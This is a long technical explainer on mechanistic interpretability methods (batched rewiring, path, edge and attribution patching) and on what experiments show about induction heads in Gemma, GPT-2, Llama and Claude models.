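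Batched rewiring can measure either quantity. To measure the broader one, the experimenter lets later attention layers read from the reference world and MLP layers read from their own stream. This is the world $M$ that the Shapley calculation needed and that Penzai's notebook did not include.

*HydraHead* (2026) uses "direct effect" more loosely, describing ordinary activation patching as measuring a component's direct effect on the output. Activation patching usually lets all later layers recompute, in which case it measures the total effect. Readers comparing "direct effects" from different papers have to check what each experiment froze.

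### MLP layers as steps on a path

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, avoided the ambiguity by naming every MLP layer on a path. They gave GPT-2 short sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which it should complete with a number above 32. In a second text, they replaced the 32 with 01, so that any component sensitive to the start year would support end years that are too early.

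In their notation, patching the path (MLP 10, logits) changes what MLP layer 10 adds to the final sum but not the input to layer 11. To measure how attention layer 10 affects the logits through MLP 10, they patched the paths (Attn 10, MLP 10, logits) and (Attn 10, MLP 10, MLP 11, logits) together. Both are necessary because MLP 10 affects the logits directly and through MLP 11.

This finer division showed that several attention heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, where their output mostly supports the start year itself. MLP layers 8 to 11 then raise the logits of the years that follow it. The heads also contribute to the logits directly, but less than the MLP layers do. The four-pass algorithm would have attributed much of the MLP layers' effect to the heads.

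To check the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave the 01 text to the whole model except along the paths they had identified. The probability on valid years minus the probability on invalid ones was 72.7 per cent, compared with 81.7 per cent in the unaltered model. When they used the 01 text only along those paths, the difference fell to −36.6 per cent.

### A hypothesis as a set of paths

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) turned this kind of check into a general method. A hypothesis is a set of paths that supposedly matter for a behaviour on a given collection of texts. These paths receive the reference text $x_r$, and all others receive a counterfactual text $x_c$. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same.

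They explain the method with a model that has only two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x .$$

The input appears four times, once for each path. If each appearance gets its own label, the paths can receive different texts:

$$G_T(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0 .$$

To test whether $f_1$ ignores the output of $f_0$, the experimenter sets $x_3$ to the counterfactual text and the other three inputs to the reference text. The layer $f_0$ then has to run once on each text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call the expanded model "treeified" because it gives every path its own copy of the layers it passes through. Penzai's two copies of each block are a much coarser version of the same idea.

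The score compares two averages. The average unexplained effect (AUE) is how much the output changes under the hypothesis, and the average total effect (ATE) is how much it changes when every path receives the counterfactual text:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{AUE}}{\text{ATE}} .$$

A high score means that the listed paths are sufficient, but the list may still be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour decided by a majority vote among identical components, where any set that contains a majority explains the output perfectly. In Gemma, any one of the four critical heads is enough for copying, so a hypothesis that named only one head's paths could score well.

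The choice of counterfactual text also determines what the test can detect. In one experiment, GPT-2 was given short phrases containing a number and a hyphen, which it usually completes with another number. Adding noise to the input of two heads lowered the probability of a numerical completion from 88.1 per cent to 82.5 for one head and 83.9 for the other. Replacing the number with a different one left the probability at 88.0 and 88.3. The two heads apparently signal that a number is present, not which number it is. Penzai's BOS knock-out resembles adding noise because it removes all the information the head carries about the text. Using a second digit string as the counterfactual would remove only the information that differs between the two strings.

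All the unimportant paths normally share one counterfactual text. If three components compute the same thing and a later one averages their outputs, sharing a text keeps the average at a value the model could produce, rather than a mixture of three texts that might never occur. Sharing also lets the software compute repeated terms only once, which is important in deep models.

### Edge patching

Edge patching changes one link between two components. An edge joins the output of an earlier component to one input of a later one, such as a head's output to another head's queries. Because the residual stream is a sum, the experimenter can change that one contribution and leave the rest of the input alone:

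$$x'_d = x_d + \sum_s m_{sd}\,\big(o_s^{\text{new}} - o_s\big).$$

Here $x_d$ is the stream that destination $d$ would read without patching, $o_s$ is the current output of source $s$, and $o_s^{\text{new}}$ is its stored output from another run. The mask $m_{sd}$ is 1 for each edge we patch and 0 otherwise. *How To Do Patching Fast* describes an implementation that stores all the new outputs in one pass and can then patch any set of edges in a second pass. The arithmetic works when normalisation happens inside each layer, as in Gemma, but not when a model normalises the residual stream itself between layers.

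A head in block 21 of Gemma 7B has 296 outgoing edges: 288 to the queries, keys and values of 96 later heads, seven to MLP layers and one to the final stream. That is far fewer than the roughly 3.1 billion routes counted earlier, because the model recomputes everything after the patched edge. The edge to the final stream is the same as Penzai's direct path. However, an edge to a later head's values includes the effects of that head's changed output through MLP layers, which Penzai's value step excluded.

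Edge patching and path patching give the same result whenever a hypothesis needs only one version of each component's input. To patch the single path from head 0.0 through an MLP layer to head 1.0, the experimenter runs the counterfactual text and patches reference activations into every edge off the path. Patching only the first edge wouldn't isolate this path, because the MLP layer's change would also reach head 1.1.

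This no longer works for two paths that cross in the same MLP layer, one from head 0.0 to head 1.0 and the other from head 0.1 to head 1.1. The layer needs two outputs, one for head 1.0 that reflects the change in head 0.0 and one for head 1.1 that reflects the change in head 0.1. Batched rewiring can hold these outputs in separate worlds, and it adds worlds only for the versions that the question requires, not for every path.

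Edge patching also can't reproduce the four-pass algorithm with a single mask on each edge between heads, because Wang and colleagues include MLP layers in those connections, and the MLP layers have to recompute their outputs.

### Estimating the effects from gradients

Testing edges one at a time is slow. *Attribution Patching* proposes estimating all the effects together from the slope of the output. If $a$ is an activation in the run on the corrupted text, $a^{\text{clean}}$ its value on the clean text and $P$ the measure of success, then

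$$\Delta P \approx \big(a^{\text{clean}} - a\big)\cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial a} .$$

Estimating the effects of patching with gradients takes two forward passes and one backward pass, or about as much compute as four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so testing each one separately at 100 positions would take 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as much compute.

The estimate for an edge is the change in the earlier component's output multiplied by the gradient at the later component's input, counting only the influence that passes through the later component. Queries, keys and values can have separate estimates. The mask gradients that Penzai used to screen its ten heads are a version of this calculation.

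In GPT-2 small, the estimates agreed well with real patches for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns. They were poor for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP layer, which in that model works much like an extension of the embedding. The estimates are linear approximations, which are most accurate for small changes, and patching either of these makes a large change.

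Three other problems bear on induction heads:

- An attention weight near 0 or 1 hardly responds to a small change, so the gradient can miss a large patch that moves it a long way.
- A later head may need a new query and a new key together. The gradient varies each while holding the other fixed, so it omits the product $\delta q\cdot\delta k$.
- If several heads can replace one another, the gradient in the intact model may be small for all of them, as it was in Gemma.

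Gradients can also overestimate an effect. In Gemma, replacing only the MLP layers with linear approximations around the ablated model gave an estimated total effect of 5.4, while the measured effect was 3.7. Taking gradients through the attention layers too would add more errors. *Attribution Patching* recommends using gradients to find candidates, then testing them with real interventions.

### Isolating one complete path

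Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, short for Isolating Path Effects, built a test for a single path from the input to the logits. For a path through components $a$, $b$ and $c$, they pass along only the change that each step produces:

$$\Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b), \qquad \Delta_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta_b) - f_c(x_c).$$

The first change, $\Delta_a$, removes the output of $a$ or replaces it with its output on another text. The last change, $\Delta_c$, is added to the final stream. No other component receives these changes, whereas an edge patch from $a$ to $b$ would let the new output of $b$ spread through the rest of the model.

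There are too many paths to test each one, so the search starts at the logits and works backwards, extending only partial paths whose effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a complete path contributes no more than its last part. That can fail when two earlier components send opposite signals to the same late head. The head's output then seems unimportant, and the search drops the head along with the two strong paths that run through it.

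On the sentences with two names, the method recovered 97.5 per cent of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6 per cent of its edges. Brunello and colleagues also entered the method in a public benchmark that measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, so lower scores are better. The method's counterfactual version scored 0.02 on GPT-2, level with ordinary edge patching, but 0.57 on the larger Qwen2.5, where the best gradient method scored 0.01. They suspect that their search, although it measures each path exactly, covered too few of the larger model's paths.

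### Patching queries, keys and values

Penzai's notebook patched queries and keys together. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, patched them separately. A query patch gives one head the query from another input. A key patch recomputes the head's attention scores using its own query and the other input's image keys. Four heads share each set of keys in this model, so overwriting the keys would have changed what all four attend to. To choose which heads to study, the researchers applied each attention patch to all 1,152 heads, one at a time. They used random heads from the same layers as controls.

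In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) swapped keys and values together to find out what information one attention route carries. They trained ten-layer transformers to convert a number $N$ to base $B$ and report the digit at position $D$. At the token that specifies $D$, a linear readout could recover the quotient $N/B^D$ almost perfectly, which suggested that the model computed it there and passed it on.

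To test this, they supplied the answer positions with keys and values from another problem and left the residual stream at the $D$ token unchanged. When the other problem differed only in $N$ or only in $B$, no answer changed. When it differed only in $D$, 99.84 per cent of the answers changed to those of the other problem. The route therefore carries the requested position, not the quotient. Patching layer 1 alone changed 67.63 per cent of the answers, so the effect is spread over several layers. Because the keys and values changed together, we can't tell from this experiment whether $D$ altered where the answer positions attended or what they copied.

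*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) tests routing more directly. The researchers patched earlier attention layers and recorded how the attention patterns of chosen later heads changed. They then replayed those patterns in a run without the patch, and in another experiment kept the patch but froze the later patterns at their unpatched values. Replaying reproduced a substantial part of the patch's effect, and freezing removed a substantial part. Replaying opens only the routing paths and freezing closes only those paths, so a difference between the effect reproduced and the effect removed would be a sign that the routing paths interact with the others.

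Freezing attention patterns is especially useful when the patch is artificial. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) proves that patching along a direction found by optimisation can increase the attention a position receives even if the head reads none of the real difference between the two texts, in which case the increase is an artifact of the patch.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), a study of how models refuse harmful requests, ran an equivalent test for MLP paths. It replaced the outputs of earlier attention layers, then restored selected later MLP layers to their original outputs. Restoring them removed 26.5 to 82.8 per cent of the effect, depending on the model and setting. Penzai's steps give the same kind of figure for Gemma 7B, where closing all the later MLP layers would remove 2.0 of the total 3.7, or 54 per cent.

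### What the methods cost

Batched rewiring needs one forward pass, but a pass with six worlds does about six times the work of an ordinary one. Much of this work is repeated, because the six worlds in Gemma 7B are identical through blocks 0 to 19. The model computes 168 blocks, but 68 would be enough if it ran the first 20 once and the last eight six times. An experimenter could do this by storing the stream after block 19 and creating the worlds there.

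| Method | Computation | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Batched rewiring | One pass, with the work of one ordinary pass per world | Each new grouping of routes needs more worlds |
| Four-pass path patching | Four passes, then one or two for each further sender | MLP routes count as part of every connection |
| Treeified path patching | One computation for each distinct version of a layer | The number of versions can grow exponentially with depth |
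| Edge patching | Two passes for any set of edges, then one for each further set | Paths that need different versions of one component can't be separated |
| Attribution patching | About four passes' work for all activations | Large changes and joint effects distort the estimate |
| Isolating one path | Only the components on the path recompute | The search can cover only a small share of the paths |

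Batched rewiring needs less memory than the fast version of edge patching when there are few worlds. Fast edge patching stores two vectors for every source at every token position. Gemma 7B has 477 sources, counting its heads, MLP layers and embedding, which makes 954 vectors per position. With six worlds, batched rewiring carries only six residual-stream vectors per position from layer to layer, though the working memory inside each layer grows sixfold. On a text of 41 tokens, the model's weights take up far more memory than either method's activations. Penzai offers the Gemma 2B notebook for machines with less memory.

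Mistakes are easy to make with all of these methods and seldom cause an error message. Forgetting to freeze an activation turns a direct effect into something closer to a total effect, as does choosing the wrong source world in batched rewiring. But several of the methods have an exact check. Patching all of a head's outgoing edges must give the same result as patching its output. A treeified model that receives the same text on every path must match the original model, and the gradient estimates for all edges into a component must add up to the estimate for that component.

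The software doesn't have to determine which test is run. For example, Wang and colleagues' four passes can run as four worlds in a single pass. The third world takes its sender's output from the first and its frozen heads from the second, and the receivers in the fourth read from the third. One pass is enough because every transfer is between worlds at the same depth.

### Which tools are still in use

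Penzai is still available, but its development seems to have stopped. beam's *Is google-deepmind/penzai still actively maintained?* (2026) dated the last code change to 22 June 2025 and classed the project as "dying". This is an automatic rating by a site that tracks software projects, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the release notes in Google DeepMind's *Releases*, where version 0.2.5 only repaired a broken test. Google does not officially support Penzai, according to its package page. The version matters when rerunning older code, because the developers planned to replace the original interface in release 0.2.0 and recommended the 0.1 series to those who wanted to keep it.

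*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) used TransformerLens, a library for reading and replacing activations, to patch individual heads in a model whose heads share keys and values. The library gives each head its own copy of the shared weights, so researchers can change one head without affecting the others. AutoCircuit, which accompanies *How To Do Patching Fast*, provides edge patching and its gradient version but not general path patching.

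Batched rewiring can be done without Penzai in a library that lets the user alter activations during a run. The worlds can be rows of an ordinary batch, and a short function can copy one row over another. That function must act on the input to a layer, not on the residual stream itself, for the same reason that Penzai puts its rewiring inside the residual wrappers.

### Choosing a method

An experimenter who starts with an unfamiliar model could proceed as follows:

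1. Decide which routes count as direct, and in particular whether MLP layers belong to them.
2. Use attribution patching to look for candidate heads and edges. Take the gradients in both the intact and the ablated model, and keep any candidate that ranks high in either.
3. Test the candidates with real edge patches, in groups as well as singly, in case some of them can replace one another.
4. Use batched rewiring if the question concerns a few broad groups of routes and how they interact, as with the four uses of an induction head's output.
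5. Use path patching if the hypothesis names particular chains of components, and isolate a single path only when there are few enough candidates to test them all.
6. Before attributing an effect to routing, replay the later attention patterns without the patch and freeze them with it.

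## Where the output of induction heads goes in the models tested so far

In a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers, an induction head's output can only go straight to the logits. The induction heads are in the second layer, so no later layer can copy their output, transform it or attend differently because of it. Olsson and colleagues regarded knock-outs with frozen attention patterns as a principled measure in such models, because the logits are then almost a sum of the heads' contributions. The open question here is what the heads take as input.

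### Paths into the heads of a two-layer model

In 2023, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to study a two-layer model with eight heads per layer. Head 0.0 (layer 0, head 0) attends mostly to the previous token, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 are the induction heads. They measured the loss (the negative log-probability of the true next token) on the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web texts.

As a baseline, they fed a different, randomly chosen text into every path through the two induction heads. This moved the loss up or down by an average of 0.702 per token, which counts as 0 per cent explained.

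They started with the minimal circuit. Under this hypothesis, in a text of the form A B … A, the query at the second A depends only on that token's embedding, the key at B only on the previous-token head, and the value at B only on B's embedding. They then added paths in three steps, and the table gives the percentage of the effect that each version explained.

| Version of the hypothesis | Values alone | Queries alone | Keys alone | All together |
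|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal circuit | 64.1 | 48.7 | 53.3 | 28.2 |
| Every layer-0 head may pass on the relevant token | 86.2 | 72.6 | 55.8 | 48.6 |
| Queries and keys may also use a window of three tokens | | | | 55.2 |
| The keys of head 1.5 may also identify the token at their own position | | | | 73.5 |

The extra layer-0 heads help because several of them attend mostly to their own position. These heads write a transformed copy of the token, which the induction heads read along with the original embedding. Including this copy hardly improved the result for keys, which suggested that earlier tokens also matter. Head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens, and the three-token window raised the joint score of queries and keys from 52.5 to 59.5 per cent. The candidate heads in Gemma 7B that respond to repeated pairs of digits may use a similar mechanism.

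The researchers found the last missing paths by looking at individual tokens. One article mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. At the second "Newport", the full model predicts "Folk" again, so it has a higher loss on "Jazz" than the patched model, which is worse at induction. The score counts this as a failure of the hypothesis because it uses absolute differences. If the researchers had compared average losses, such improvements would have cancelled errors elsewhere and made the hypothesis look better than it was.

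The patched model was also worse at predicting names that had already occurred, even where the preceding token gave no reason to expect them. Besides induction, head 1.5 apparently makes earlier tokens more likely to be predicted again in general, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call parroting. Parroting requires the head's keys to identify the token at their own position, which the earlier hypotheses had left out. Without that information, the hypothesis failed to explain 24 per cent of the effect on tokens where induction helps, but 54 per cent on uncommon tokens that repeat.

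About a quarter of the total effect remained unexplained, even in so small a model, so the minimal circuit is a poor guide to what an induction head reads. The experiment doesn't test the value, routing and MLP paths that follow a head in a deeper model, because every hypothesis assumes the direct path.

### A pointer to a name in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has twelve layers, and the induction heads that Wang and colleagues identified are in layers 5 and 6, which leaves many later layers that can use their output. In the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", that output passes through two more groups of heads before it affects the choice between the names.

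| Source | Destination | Input used |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11, at "went" | Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9, at the second "John" | Keys |
| Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 | S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, at "to" | Values |
| Less precise induction heads 5.8 and 5.9 | The same S-inhibition heads | Keys |
| S-inhibition heads | Name-mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, at "to" | Queries |
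| Name-mover heads | Logits | Final residual stream |

At the second "John", the induction heads attend to "went", the word that followed the first "John". Normally this would make "went" more likely as the next word, which doesn't help choose a name. The S-inhibition heads are named for reducing attention to the subject of the sentence, here John. From "to", they attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51 and copy the induction heads' output from that position. Their own output then changes the queries of the name movers, which attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copy her name.

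Wang and colleagues tested what the induction heads write by replacing their outputs with outputs from altered sentences. They also replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" straight to the first. When the altered sentences changed where the repeated name first occurred, the logit difference between the names fell by at least 88 per cent as much as when the researchers patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the sentences changed the repeated name but kept its position, the fall was less than 8 per cent of that amount. The combined output of these heads therefore mainly indicates a position in the text. Because the experiment patched both kinds of head at once, it doesn't show how much of this positional information comes from the induction heads.

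The S-inhibition heads also use some information about the name itself. Patching their outputs with every combination of the two signals gave logit differences close to

$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}} .$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Reversing both signals changed the measured difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model's output favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

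The individual induction heads also matter when the researchers keep only the 26 heads of the circuit and replace all the others with averages. This reduced model has a logit difference of about 3.1, which falls to 0.97 without the four induction heads. Restoring only head 5.5 raises it to 2.12, and restoring only head 6.9 raises it to 1.46. Heads outside the circuit can't compensate here, so knocking out the same heads might do less damage in the full model.

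The circuit also led to a prediction that can be tested on ordinary text, without replacing activations. If the model avoids names that occur twice, a second mention of Mary should make it choose the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" lowered the average logit difference to 1.23 and raised the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. Adding a sentence about John instead left the difference at 3.64. This supports the part of the explanation about repeated names, but it doesn't test which heads detect them.

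In the terms used for Gemma, the main route is a routing path. It begins like a value path, since the S-inhibition heads copy what the induction heads stored, but it affects the logits by changing a later head's queries. Repeating Penzai's six-world experiment on this task would probably show little effect at the value step, because the name movers would still receive the ablated model's queries. Most of the effect would probably appear only once it could also pass through queries and keys. Wang and colleagues' path tests can't separate MLP paths from the rest.

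This 2022 result is about a small model, and the researchers themselves found a serious gap in it. An automated search identified sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 in logit difference. Later experiments by Gong and colleagues, in which backup heads took over from the main name movers, partly explain this gap. Newer studies of larger models have mostly instead examined what kind of content induction heads copy.

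### Copying tokens and copying words

Penzai's notebook left it unclear how Gemma could still copy the sentences of the alarm message without its ten strongest induction heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* offers a plausible explanation, based on four other models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Besides the induction heads that copy single tokens, these models have concept induction heads that copy the meaning of a whole word.

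The researchers searched for both kinds with activation patching. They took a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice and replaced the first occurrence with other tokens, so that there was nothing to copy. They then inserted one head's output from the intact text at the end of the second occurrence. If the next token of the original sequence became more likely, they counted the head as a token copier. For concept heads, they ended the sequence with a name several tokens long and measured

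$$P(c_2 \mid \text{head patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{nothing patched}),$$

where $c_2$ is the second token of the name.

The token score and the concept score cover different paths. The token score measures the prediction at the patched position, so it can include the direct path. The concept score measures the prediction of $c_2$, which the model makes one position later. Only an attention head can carry information there, so this score excludes the direct path. At least one later head has to read the patched position through its keys or values, and the score doesn't separate these two routes. MLP layers may also transform the vector before or after a head moves it.

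The highest-scoring concept heads and token heads overlapped little. Concept heads tended to be in early to middle layers and to attend to the last token of a word, while token heads attended to the next token. The researchers repeated the test with random tokens in place of the name to check whether some heads simply copy several tokens at once. The largest effect on the second token was at least three times smaller than with real names.

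They then knocked out heads in a new task. The prompt lists ten words in one language and gives their English translations in the same order, and the model has to continue the second list. Other versions ask for synonyms, antonyms or exact copies of random tokens. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over random documents. Without its token heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy random tokens, but it could still translate. Removing concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms, but not exact copying. Llama-2-7B could copy English words without either group. The results were similar in two of the other models and less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

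Without its top 32 token heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences it had been asked to copy. It rearranged the clauses and replaced "in many cases" with "many times". Llama-3-8B, given a short Python loop, wrote a one-line list comprehension instead. These are selected examples, but they show how a model can preserve a text's meaning after losing access to the exact tokens.

This fits the Gemma result well, since the alarm message consists of meaningful sentences and a random digit string has almost no meaning to copy. It also helps explain why Penzai's search missed the heads involved, because a score based on random digits favors heads that attend to the next token, and a head that attends to the ends of words may score poorly. An experimenter could test the explanation in Gemma by looking for concept heads and knocking them out together with the ten token heads. If the model then failed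 to copy the alarm message, the concept heads were probably copying it when only the token heads were knocked out.

Another experiment shows that concept heads do not determine the output language. The researchers ran Llama-2-7B on a prompt that translates a word from Spanish to Italian, then inserted the outputs of its top 80 concept heads into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to write the Chinese translation of the Spanish word. For example, when the Spanish word meant "child", it tended to write the Chinese word for "child".

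Simple addition could be enough to combine the meaning with the language, without a later MLP or attention layer. Suppose one vector raises the logit of "child" by 3 in every language, and another raises the logit of every Chinese word by 3. The logit of the Chinese word for "child" would then rise by 6, more than any other. The patching experiment lets all later layers respond, so it can't distinguish this direct path from value, routing or MLP paths. A four-world version could isolate the direct path by restoring the concept heads' output only in the final sum.

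### Conflicting results on few-shot learning

A few-shot prompt contains several solved examples of a task and one new case. The model has to work out the task from the examples, so copying an earlier token is often not enough. Two groups of researchers have removed induction heads from models during such tasks and reached very different conclusions about how much the heads matter.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed the 1 or 3 per cent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from Llama-3-8B and the larger InternLM2-20B. They removed each head by replacing its output with its average output over unrelated English sentences. In some tasks, the model has to use the meaningless labels "Foo" and "Bar" to mark whether a short string of letters follows a pattern. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy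 in per cent after ten examples, where guessing would give 50.

| Task | Unaltered model | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Only their induction attention blocked | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two letters repeat, as in X H X H | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| One letter, then another three times | 91.5 | 52.9 | 58.9 | 84.6 |
| A five-letter mirror pattern | 80.4 | 50.7 | 52.3 | 71.5 |
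| Pairs of word categories, such as a fruit and an animal | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |

In the column for blocked attention, the heads stay in the model but can't attend to tokens that followed an earlier token similar to the current one. On the letter tasks, this causes most of the drop in performance that removing the heads causes. The random heads, which came from the same layers, mattered much less. Crosbie and Shutova also report that on ordinary language tasks, removing induction heads brought accuracy with examples close to accuracy without examples.

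Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they gave the model prompts with shuffled answers, which made the examples useless. They replaced one head's output with its average over correct prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using 26 tasks to find the heads and 19 others to test the effect of removing heads.

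In the first experiment, removing the top induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. The two kinds of head are related, though few heads ranked near the top for both. The top 2 per cent of each kind overlapped by at most 15 per cent, and seven models had no overlap, but in most models the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads. A second experiment therefore left the top function-vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads then reduced accuracy only slightly more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy severely.

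This explains much of the conflict. Crosbie and Shutova selected heads by prefix matching alone, so they may have removed some heads that also represent the task. Blocking the heads' induction attention doesn't rule this out, because a head could use the same attention to collect information about the task.

The tasks could explain some of the remaining difference. After a few examples, a model probably recognises many of the natural-language tasks that Yin and Steinhardt used, whereas with letter patterns and arbitrary labels it has to compare the new string with earlier ones. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by running the letter tasks while protecting function-vector heads. If accuracy still fell close to chance, the type of task would explain the difference.

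The choice of replacement seems less important. Yin and Steinhardt replaced each head's output with its average over prompts from their own tasks, which preserves anything the head writes on all of those prompts. An average over unrelated sentences removes that too, so it might do more damage. But their main finding also held when they replaced the outputs with zeros or with the output of another head.

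The older view that induction heads are the main mechanism behind learning from context relied partly on a measure other than few-shot accuracy. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's loss on the 500th and 50th tokens of a text to see how much it benefits from a longer context. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads, the reverse of what they saw for few-shot accuracy. The gap shrank as the models grew.

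The measure can also improve when a model gets worse. Olsson and colleagues saw an apparent increase in learning from context after removing most other heads. Some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge or the earlier text. If a knock-out damages the model's general knowledge, the earlier text helps more in predicting these tokens, and the difference in loss grows. A change in this measure is therefore weak evidence about copying.

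These removals don't show which of the four uses is responsible, because each closes all routes from a head at once. The same is true of a variant in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), which sets the removed heads' outputs to zero but leaves their attention patterns unchanged. Later heads can still change their own patterns in response, so the removal can still affect the model's output through routing paths.

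In the translation experiments in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, patching function-vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made Llama-2-7B answer in English without changing the meaning. Patching concept heads changed the meaning but kept the language. But the two groups overlap, because the strongest concept head is also the strongest function-vector head in both Llama models.

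Some heads also change their role during training. In seven Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later declined, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. They suggest that learning induction may help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. That would explain why the two scores are related, though some function-vector heads never had a high induction score.

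### Tracing attention to features

Knocking out a head can show that its attention matters without showing what caused that attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to break down the attention scores of Anthropic's models using sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of features. Each feature is a direction in the stream that tends to have a recognisable meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle".

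If $f_i$ are the feature directions, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are their strengths at the query and key positions, the attention score before the softmax is approximately

$$\Big(\sum_i a_i f_i\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK} \Big(\sum_j b_j f_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\; f_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, f_j .$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. Each term corresponds to one pair of features, so the researchers can list the pairs that contribute most. The full version also has terms for constant biases and for the part of the stream the features don't capture.

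Given a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with another "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Previous-token heads add a feature to the first "Sally" indicating that the token before it was "Aunt". But the heads that bring "Sally" to the end of the prompt also attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. In a version with "Aunt Mary Sue", matches on "Mary" and on aunt or uncle names contributed independently to the attention score.

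The researchers tested this by suppressing the feature for aunt and uncle names at the "Sally" token, but only where the relevant heads compute their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. Because the values stayed the same, the effect must have started with a change in where those heads attended. This goes beyond the results for the two-layer model, where the paths into the keys carried information about nearby tokens but the tests did not show what that information meant.

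Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. They suspect that later heads normally compensate by starting to attend to "Sally" when the earlier heads stop. If so, the output of the earlier heads has a routing path that reduces its own importance, because later heads don't attend to "Sally" when earlier heads have already copied her name. The negative query and key step in Gemma 7B fits this explanation, though it could have a different cause.

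Of the methods described here, this one best shows why a head attends to a token, and it can also reveal routing between heads. It is weaker at showing how tokens compete for attention. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because no other token matches well, and the researchers still have to look for such causes by hand. The contributions the method calculates through an MLP layer may also hold only for the prompt being studied.

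### The same head on different texts

The two main induction heads in GPT-2 small, 5.5 and 6.9, point to a name in one kind of text and help predict the next token in another. On repeated random sequences, Wang and colleagues found both heads among the five with the highest induction scores and among the twenty that contributed most to the correct next token. Most of the name movers also help predict the next token in repeated random text. Kamath and colleagues therefore label heads by what they do on the prompt they are studying and don't expect the labels to hold for text in general.

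The same head can play different roles without different weights. Its output may contain both a token's identity and information about where that token was, and later heads may use one or the other. In the sentences with names, the S-inhibition heads respond to the position, while in random repeats the copied token is useful. In Gemma, the direct path and the MLP layers contributed most, and this difference from GPT-2 could therefore come from the texts as much as from the models.

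To find out, the experimenter can run both texts through the same model with the same worlds. For heads 5.5 and 6.9 in GPT-2 small, one would expect the direct path to contribute more on random repeats, and the query and key step more on sentences with names. Both texts should get the same kind of knock-out, because a replacement that removes position information in one text and token information in the other could produce the same contrast by itself.
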